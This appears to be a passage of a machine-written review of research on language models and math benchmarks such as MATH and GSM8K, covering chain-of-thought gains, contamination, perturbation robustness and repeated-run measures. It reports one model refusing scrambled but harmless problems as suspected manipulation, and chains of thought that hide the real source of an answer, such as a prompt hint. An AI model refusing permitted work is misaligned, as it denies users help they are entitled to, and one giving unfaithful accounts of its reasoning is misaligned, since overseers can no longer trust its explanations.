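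*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer with fixed precision, as on real hardware, can compute anything a circuit with T gates can if it writes out T steps. Without written steps, such a transformer is weaker even than TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, adds that a transformer with no limit on its steps can simulate any Turing machine.

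Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding a list of numbers and taking the remainder is easy to do in parallel, and the models could learn it without writing out steps. The other three tasks were combining a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these, models without steps needed many layers or failed, while models with steps needed only a few layers. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Models that answered directly were mostly below 60% accurate, while models trained on worked steps even solved longer problems than those they had trained on.

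These theorems have limited relevance to MATH. They describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but MATH problems are short, and a large model may have enough layers for many of them. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. And some calculations that models get wrong do not require much depth in principle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) points out that multiplication, division and sorting all lie within TC⁰, so the theorems do not explain why a model might fail to multiply two long numbers directly. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much writing out steps helps on real problems.

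### Gains measured in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. Across 1,218 comparisons, chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1% with direct answers.

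They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, telling each model either to think step by step or to give its answer immediately. Some of their results on MATH were:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 12.4% | 6.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 47.2% | 33.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 64.4% | 41.6 points |
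| GPT-4o mini | 24.3% | 69.6% | 45.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4% | 62.1% | 22.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 73.3% | 38.1 points |

The paper's text gives the largest gains as 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 on GSM8K, both from the two Llama 3.1 models. Its full table lists slightly larger gains of 45.3 points for GPT-4o mini on MATH and 67.2 for Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K.

These scores fill a gap left by the Minerva paper, which had no direct-answer scores on MATH. Between 2021 and 2024, the best direct-answer score in these tests rose from GPT-2's 6.9% to 39.4%, while the best score with a single written solution rose from 5.3% to 73.3%. Models became much better at answering directly, but more than half of the improvement appeared only when they wrote out their steps. This comparison is rough because the prompts and grading differed between the two tests.

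Writing out steps made little difference on questions of common sense or reading comprehension. On PIQA, a set of common-sense questions, GPT-4o scored 95.9% with steps and 95.5% without. Steps helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, but as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question itself or in the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work benefits from writing out the steps. Solving a word problem requires a plan, which turns the words into a calculation, and then carrying out that plan. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The team had models write their plans as short Python programs and compared three ways of finishing: the model gave the program's result immediately,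 worked through the program step by step, or left Python to run it.

For most models and datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain over a direct answer. Working through the plan step by step was much more accurate than stating the result immediately, and using Python to carry it out was usually more accurate still. GPT-4o's score with written steps fell from 95.8% to 60.3% on a version of GSM8K that put larger numbers in the same problems. The problems still required the same plans, so many of the new errors were probably in the calculation, although GPT-4o may also have seen some of the original problems in training.

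This part of the study used grade-school problems and logic puzzles, where planning a solution is usually easier than carrying it out. That is often not true of competition problems, such as the MATH example with the answer √109. Writing out steps may help with planning there too, since it lets a model try an approach and start again if it fails, but the experiment did not test this.

### Models that write steps unasked

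Sprague and colleagues checked where in the response each model gave its answer, to make sure that direct answers came early. But in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined had nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. If it does, both responses contain a chain of thought, and the gain from chain-of-thought prompting looks smaller than it is.

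Ariel and colleagues measured the effect by putting every question to each model in three ways:

- **Chain of thought.** The prompt asked the model to think step by step.
- **Requested direct answer.** The prompt asked for the final answer only, without any working.
- **Forced direct answer.** The prompt was the same, but the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

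Twenty-nine open models with up to 35 billion parameters were asked for direct answers, with any separate reasoning mode switched off. On MATH-500, 43% of these answers were longer than 16 tokens. A language model used as a judge found reasoning in 68% of a sample of the long answers and in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models still wrote long answers a third of the time.

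The long answers were also more accurate than forced answers to the same questions (38.0% compared with 17.7%), though less accurate than chains of thought (46.9%). Models tended to write more on harder questions, where steps are most useful.

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested direct answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and by 16.0 points over forced ones (12.5 to 19.5). A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. Let C be the accuracy with a chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

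gain over requested answers = (1 − w)(C − F).

Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the problems, so the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Writing out the steps probably adds closer to 16 points than 2.7, but forcing an immediate answer can cause errors of its own. In one problem, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When prompted for the answer alone, a smaller Qwen model still wrote out the rule about reciprocals and correctly gave 3/2. When the reply already began with an open answer box, the same model filled in 10 × 3/2, which is the result of the division rather than the multiplier. This mistake looks more like a misreading of the question than a lack of computation.

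Even 16 points is much less than GPT-4o's 38 in 2024. The problems and prompts differed, but newer models may also do more in a single pass or have memorized more of MATH's published answers.

The choice of method also changes which models seem to benefit more from writing out steps. On MATH-500, in 21% of all pairs among the 29 models, the model with the larger gain over requested answers had the smaller gain over forced ones. Each extra point of direct-answer accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain over forced answers, but only 0.03 more over requested answers. Stronger models therefore gain much more from steps than the usual comparison suggests, at least among models of this size.

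Meincke and colleagues found in 2025, according to a summary by Ariel and colleagues, that chain-of-thought prompts still help ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but make a negligible difference to reasoning models. The study compared these prompts with requests for an answer and with questions that carried no instruction. The result is good evidence that asking a reasoning model for steps is now pointless, but it isn't evidence that the steps themselves contribute nothing.

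### Worked examples and thinking modes

Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, can now make models perform worse. DeepSeek found this with R1, and Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, report a similar effect in some earlier models. They tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K. None is a reasoning model like R1, though Mistral trained one of them, Mathstral, specifically for mathematics.

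| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Worked examples from GSM8K, best result | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Worked examples by the model itself, best result | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Adding human-written examples from the dataset to the prompt lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points compared with the question alone. Qwen lost only 1 point, although the paper's text gives the loss as about 5 because it leaves out the more favourable prompt format. Llama, which sometimes stated an answer first and then tried to justify it, gained 13 points from the same examples. Examples that a model had written itself did little or no harm. This supports Pushkin and colleagues' explanation that when a model can already write a solution, human-written examples distract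 it by making it copy an unfamiliar style.

Some examples can suppress the steps. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with only their answers in the prompt, the share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0% on GSM8K, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. The same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points with forced answers, where there was no reasoning to suppress.

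Some recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before the response itself. Vals AI tested five models on MATH-500 with this mode on and off:

| Model | On | Off | Gap | Seconds per response, on and off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 91.4% | 71.2% | 20.2 points | 42.8 and 12.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.6% | 76.8% | 14.8 points | 94.2 and 5.5 |
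| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 90.3% | 3.5 points | 63.5 and 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.4% | 93.0% | 2.4 points | 46.0 and 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 91.8% | 91.6% | 0.2 points | 23.7 and 9.5 |

The table appears to compare a long chain of thought with a shorter one, rather than with none. Vals AI's prompt included a worked solution, so models probably wrote out their working even with thinking off. In that mode, Claude Opus 4.1 took 31 seconds per response, far longer than it would need for a bare answer. The extra length clearly helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose errors fell from 116 to 42 out of 500. For Opus 4.1 and Gemini, the gap is within the margin of error of about 3 points.

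Other attempts to stop reasoning models from thinking have also had mixed results. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models wrote less when they skipped the thinking stage but were also less accurate. *LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the same mathematics questions as yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions, and found that the amount of working that remained depended on the format. Comparing models with and without reasoning is also getting harder, because by late 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

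### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can depend on its written steps even when they do not accurately describe how it reached the answer. It can also write a plausible derivation for an answer it already had. Researchers have tested for the first mainly by altering the chain of thought, and for the second by looking for influences on the answer that do not appear in it.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write a chain of thought for problems from MATH-500 and AIME. They then altered the finished chain and had the model answer from the new version:

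- **Chain erased.** Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.
- **Sentences shuffled.** The change did no harm.
- **Tokens shuffled.** Accuracy fell as much as when the chain was missing.
- **Only the first part kept.** Accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

The first result is strong evidence that these models could not solve most of the problems in one pass. The others suggest that a model largely copies its final answer from a result already stated in the chain. They do not show that each step led to the next, because the researchers made their changes only after the model had finished reasoning.

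Lanham and colleagues had run similar experiments in 2023. He and colleagues point out that when accuracy falls in any of these experiments, the cause may be the missing reasoning or the model's inability to handle a damaged chain. To address this, they calculate a task's ceiling, the highest accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach. A transformer without its chain cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. If the transformer exceeds it with a chain, no constant-depth circuit could have written that chain, so the chain's tokens must build on one another.

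To test this, researchers used a task in which the input is a list of permutations of five objects and the answer is the single permutation with the same effect as applying them all in order. There are 60 possible answers, and He and colleagues' theory predicts that a model without a chain can only guess once the list is long enough. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each permutation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate expected from guessing. The models therefore needed the written steps for this task. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on MATH-500 without a chain, so it is still hard to tell how much the steps contribute there.

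Extra tokens without content can, at best, partly replace a chain of thought. Rows of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, but He and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which filler or pause tokens reproduced some of the gains from a chain of thought. Both findings are compatible with the theory. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, which may help on some problems, but it adds no depth, so it cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling.

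A different kind of experiment has shown that chains of thought often fail to state the true reasons for an answer (Turpin and colleagues, 2023, and Chen and colleagues, 2025, both cited by He and colleagues). A model might, for instance, take its answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Researchers also found correct answers with unsound steps in Minerva's solutions, and later in those of GPT-5 and o4-mini. These are hard to explain if the steps are a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Some were lucky, but a model that has memorized an answer could produce the same kind of solution.

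These findings do not contradict the experiments with erased chains. The theorems by He and colleagues concern the information a chain carries, and they hold even if the chain is unfaithful or people cannot read it. A chain can contain the intermediate results a model needs and still leave out why the model preferred one approach to another.

How much the written steps contribute may also differ from problem to problem. Qwen4-Max scored 16 points higher when it wrote out steps than when it had to answer immediately, but as the most accurate of 36 models, it probably solved most of the problems either way. When a model can solve a problem in a single pass, a correct derivation is weak evidence of how it found the answer.

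## Altered problems, leaked problems and repeated runs

A model may answer a MATH problem correctly because it can solve it, or because the problem and its answer were in its training data. The second case, called contamination, is a particular risk for MATH because its problems and solutions have been public since 2021. A memorised answer doesn't help once the problem changes, and a lucky answer may not recur on the next attempt. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses the term "robustness issue" for performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

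### Minerva's three checks in 2022

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the 62-billion-parameter Minerva for memorisation in three ways, first by searching its training data. They took the 100 problems that the model had solved with the largest majorities, since it should give a memorised answer consistently, and looked for similar passages in the mathematical web pages it had trained on. They read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The search did not cover the general text used earlier to train PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, so it could have missed some copies.

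Next, they edited 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers, and compared its accuracy on the two versions over many sampled solutions. The model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. This result is more convincing because choosing only solved problems should, if anything, have favoured the originals. But 20 problems are too few to reveal a small effect.

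Finally, they compared the model's solutions with MATH's reference solutions. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of the model's 256 solutions was correct and closely matched the reference. These solutions tended to be short, so some probably matched by coincidence. When the team discarded the solutions most similar to the references and repeated the vote, accuracy hardly changed.

### Completing truncated problems

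Most developers do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot search it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, instead gave models the beginning of a problem and let them continue. One prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed the original problem exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, although nothing in the prompt suggests 2²⁴. It then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors.

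The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the models, so the fall to zero is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama's rates were 2.4% and 1.0%. Some of Qwen's continuations included coherent derivations and Python code, so the training text probably contained worked solutions as well as problems.

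These figures do not show how much contamination raised Qwen's scores, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised.

Testers can remove problems known to overlap with training or validation data, but this may leave them with few problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) starts with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026. It drops 53 that overlap with the DAPO training set and two that overlap with validation data. Only six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remain.

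### Gains from random rewards

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards correct answers, as in DeepSeek's training of R1. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on standard mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving each solution a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became noticeably more accurate on MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

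Much of Qwen's gain came from learning a format. The official chat template had lowered the untrained model's score, and training largely restored the score it already reached without the template.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to memorised answers, which random rewards can bring out because of the clipping rule in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. With a limit of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before the rule takes effect, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and the net push is upwards. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever already has a high probability, which on MATH-500 was often the correct answer.

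To test this explanation, the team needed problems that no model could have seen. They generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and kept 300 for validation. The answers had long decimal expansions, such as 8586.00036544592, so an exact match was rare and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

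r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

Accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Inverting the rewards made performance collapse.

The result fits the contamination explanation but does not prove it, because long decimal calculations also differ from MATH problems in other ways. Shao and colleagues had suggested that random rewards bring out useful habits a model already has, such as reasoning in code. Under either explanation, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 alone is weak evidence that a training method teaches new mathematics.

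### New numbers, same method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually makes a memorised answer wrong but leaves the method intact. For Functional MATH (2024), Srivastava and colleagues turned MATH problems into templates whose numbers a program can vary. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models of the time, the best of which was GPT-4, lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on the varied problems.

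Researchers ran similar tests with GSM8K's grade-school problems in 2024. GSM1k consists of newly written problems in the same style, and its creators attributed part of the drop in accuracy from GSM8K to memorisation. GSM-Symbolic varies the names and numbers in 100 of the original problems. According to Kutakh's summary of its results in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 15% with new names and numbers, and by up to 65% with an added clause that seemed relevant but was not.

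Altering the problems now lowers accuracy much less. Kutakh gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. With a chain of thought, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the altered version in 5. The drop was 1.7 points when the model wrote a single program and 1.4 when it wrote and ran code step by step, so using code did not reduce it.

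Even this small drop is uncertain, because the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 templates, and one ambiguous template can cause many failures. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannolis, buys 60 more, and also buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has. The code methods failed on 9 of the 11 altered versions of this problem, and the chain of thought failed on 2.

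Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made a wider range of changes to the same 100 problems. The study used 4,473 tests, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change, and four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and new formatting well. But conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the task, pushed every model below 80% of its normal accuracy at some level of severity. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. Missing an impossible premise is a failure to understand the problem, whereas conflicting instructions mainly test which instruction a model follows.

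### Changes that break the method

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether models could also tell when a familiar method no longer applies. Twelve PhD students made two edited versions of each of 279 level 5 problems from MATH, both with a different answer from the original. The simple version can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version changes the text only slightly but is meant to make that method fail.

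In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, ten are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

A simple edit could seat twelve people instead of ten. The same method then gives 12 consecutive groups out of 220, or 3/55.

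In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. They still have to occupy consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. This is true of 2 of the 6 possible seating orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and about 3 of the 10 errors were of this kind. The original method still supplies most of the solution, so the line between simple and hard edits is not sharp.

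The models had to solve the problems without running code, because a brute-force search would have been enough for many of them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
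| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Simple edits made almost no difference to the two reasoning models at the top, and a gap of a few points on 279 problems can easily be due to chance. MetaMath, an older open model specialised in mathematics, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, a drop like those on Functional MATH. The loss was entirely on problems from MATH's training set, where its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3%. On problems from the test set, it went from 5.2% to 7.8%. Developers are free to train on the training set, but most of what MetaMath had gained from it disappeared when the problems changed.

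Hard edits lowered every model's score, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these problems also require harder mathematics. A model that had memorised nothing would therefore probably do worse on them too. To look for memorisation more directly, the team examined 20 errors by each of two models and judged that o1-mini had wrongly carried something over from the original problem in about 40% of its errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. With only 20 errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

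One of these errors is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The original problem asks for all integers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The edited version asks for the smallest integer n with ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly solved the harder, edited equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original question would require, instead of only the smallest.

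Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.0% to 77.1% on simple edits, but only from 39.4% to 43.0% on hard ones. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems it had previously missed and missed 24 it had previously solved. The team concluded that the example had misled the model on the problems it newly missed. But some of these changes would have happened anyway. If a model solves a problem half the time, one of two attempts will succeed and the other fail half the time.

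Faulty edits are unlikely to explain such large drops. A second annotator checked every answer, and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from theirs. That recheck would have missed any error that o1-mini also made.

### The same mathematics in scrambled text

New numbers can make a problem's arithmetic harder, and hard edits can make the whole problem harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoided both effects by changing the text of problems without changing the mathematics. It scrambled AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing in a second problem word by word, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original for every change except the simplest, which only inserted double negatives.

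| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's accuracy dropped because of refusals rather than wrong reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The open models, Qwen3 and Nemotron, attempted the problems but may have failed to recover the text. When the 2024 problems ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of them and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Tokens often span several characters, so a layout that separates the characters of each word is especially hard for models to read. Decoding the text also used some of the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and answers that reached the limit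 counted as wrong. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4 does not depend on a familiar presentation, but weaker evidence that the open models cannot do the mathematics.

An average can also hide a single change that defeats a model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) judges each problem by the change that does the most damage. If a₀ is a model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original and a_φ its accuracy after a rewrite of type φ, the largest drop is

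Δ = max over φ of (a₀ − a_φ).

The labels apply only to problems that the model always solves in their original form (a₀ = 1). Its success counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. The seven types of rewrite include rephrasing, typing errors, distracting text and an added premise that makes the problem unsolvable. If a model solves a problem in 95% of attempts after rephrasing but in only 70% when the text contains a distraction, Δ is at least 0.30 and the success counts as spurious. Taking the worst of seven results is a strict test, but with few attempts per rewrite, chance alone could produce some large drops.

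### Success on every attempt

Another way to test reliability is to give a model the same unaltered problem several times. Testers use three measures of success:

- **pass@1** is the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over the problems. Testers often estimate it from several attempts, and some call the average over 16 attempts avg@16.
- **pass@k** is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.
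- **All-of-k** is the share of problems that it solves in every one of k attempts.

Testers can estimate the last two from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes N attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k) and all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first formula subtracts the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong, and the second gives the chance that they are all right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version of the round-table problem in 10 of 20 attempts. For k = 4, its pass@4 on that problem is 1 − 210/4845, or about 96%, and its all-of-4 is 210/4845, or about 4%.

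Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose model A always solves the same 80% of problems and never solves the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, independently of its other attempts:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | more than 99.99% |
| All-of-8 | 80% | 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% |

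Model B is better if a program can check the answers, because a few attempts will almost always produce a correct one. Majority voting would also bring it close to 100%, but would not help model A. If someone asks model B the same question eight times, though, it will probably give at least one wrong answer. Model A's failures are easier to anticipate, since one test of each problem shows which ones it cannot solve. G-Pass@k requires a chosen number of successes between one and k, such as at least six out of eight. Model B would meet that standard on about 80% of problems.

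Real models usually fall between these two extremes. Minerva, for example, could sometimes solve many of the MATH problems that it usually got wrong.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. One of Kutakh's problems is to find how many hours a week Mike spends writing to his pen pals. The answer is 3, but Claude Haiku 4.5, using step-by-step code, answered 6 on all eight attempts at the original, apparently because it counted the letters Mike received as well as those he sent. It solved a version with altered names and numbers on five of eight attempts, so the original was harder in this case.

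The way testers run a model adds more variation. Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning has moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task, according to Golsefid's summary of work by Sclar and colleagues (2024). Hochlehnert and colleagues' results from different computing clusters suggest that hardware and software matter too. To measure the effect of altering a problem, testers therefore need to run the original several times under the same conditions. Otherwise, they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for a drop in accuracy caused by the alteration.

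## Arithmetic, algebra, number theory, geometry and counting compared

MATH's overall score is an average over seven subjects, and models improved at different rates in each. In 2023, GPT-4 with a chain of thought solved 71.6% of prealgebra problems but only 36.5% in geometry and 23.4% in intermediate algebra. Running code closed most of the gap in number theory but much less of it in geometry. By 2026 the leading models made so few errors on MATH that their scores no longer differed measurably between subjects. On harder contest problems, models were still weaker in geometry and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) than in algebra.

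### The seven subjects on MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues broke down their 2021 scores by subject, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for the models of 2023:

| Subject | GPT-3, 2021 | GPT-3.5, 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4 with code | GPT-4 with code, checks and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 7.7% | 53.8% | 71.6% | 86.3% | 91.6% |
| Algebra | 6.0% | 49.1% | 70.8% | 83.6% | 95.6% |
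| Counting and probability | 4.7% | 29.7% | 53.1% | 70.6% | 89.0% |
| Number theory | 4.4% | 33.4% | 49.6% | 77.2% | 94.1% |
| Geometry | 3.1% | 22.3% | 36.5% | 53.4% | 64.9% |
| Precalculus | 4.0% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 51.5% | 67.8% |
| Intermediate algebra | 4.4% | 14.6% | 23.4% | 50.1% | 74.4% |
| All of MATH | 5.2% | 34.1% | 50.4% | 69.7% | 84.3% |

GPT-3 gave direct answers, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought. The last column shows results for a weighted vote over 16 solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues published Minerva's per-subject results as a chart, so the table omits them.

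A subject has about 700 test problems on average, which gives a margin of error of nearly 2 points for scores around 5% and 4 points for scores around 50%. The small differences in the GPT-3 column are therefore uncertain. The largest GPT-2 even scored highest in precalculus (8.8%) and lowest in number theory (4.8%). Many of these early right answers were probably guesses. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, its geometry score rose from 1.0% to 7.1%, a larger gain than in any other subject, perhaps because it had learned what geometry answers usually look like.

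By 2023 the differences between subjects were large, and how advanced the mathematics was evidently mattered at least as much as the topic. GPT-4 scored 47 points lower on intermediate algebra than on algebra, although both consist mostly of work with equations and functions. The gap between algebra and geometry was 34 points. MATH's difficulty levels cannot separate these two effects, because they rank problems only within a subject.

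### What code repaired

With code, checks and voting, GPT-4 made about 88% fewer errors in number theory and 85% fewer in algebra than it did with a single chain of thought, but only 56% fewer in precalculus and 45% fewer in geometry. Part of the improvement may come from differences between the two versions of GPT-4, but that would not explain why errors fell so much more in number theory than in geometry.

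Programs are well suited to number theory problems because the answers are whole numbers, which a computer can often test one by one. Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive integer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. A model reasoning in words needs a theorem or a long search, while a program can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 23.

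GPT-4 used code for algebra as well as for arithmetic and searching. Zhou and colleagues report that it used SymPy, a computer algebra library, in about 42% of its solutions, and Python's basic mathematics library in 16%. SymPy can expand and factor expressions and solve equations exactly, which probably helps explain why GPT-4's score in intermediate algebra more than doubled.

Telling the model to check its answer in code added 8.4 points in number theory, 6.7 in counting and probability, and 6.5 in intermediate algebra. It added only 0.6 points in geometry, well within the margin of error. Prealgebra gained just 0.2 points, but the model was already right 86% of the time in that subject, whereas geometry had plenty of room for improvement.

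Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry often requires a model to interpret images as well as text. A related reason is that a program can check a calculation but not the model's reading of the figure. If the model misplaces a point, the solution and the check will probably both use the wrong position. Voting helped more, raising geometry from 54.0% to 64.9%, so on many problems the model must have found the right answer in some attempts but not others.

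### Subject or difficulty

Newer models get too few MATH problems wrong for a breakdown by subject to show much. Gemini 3 Pro missed 18 of 500 problems in Vals AI's test, an average of fewer than three per subject. Researchers have therefore compared subjects on other tests.

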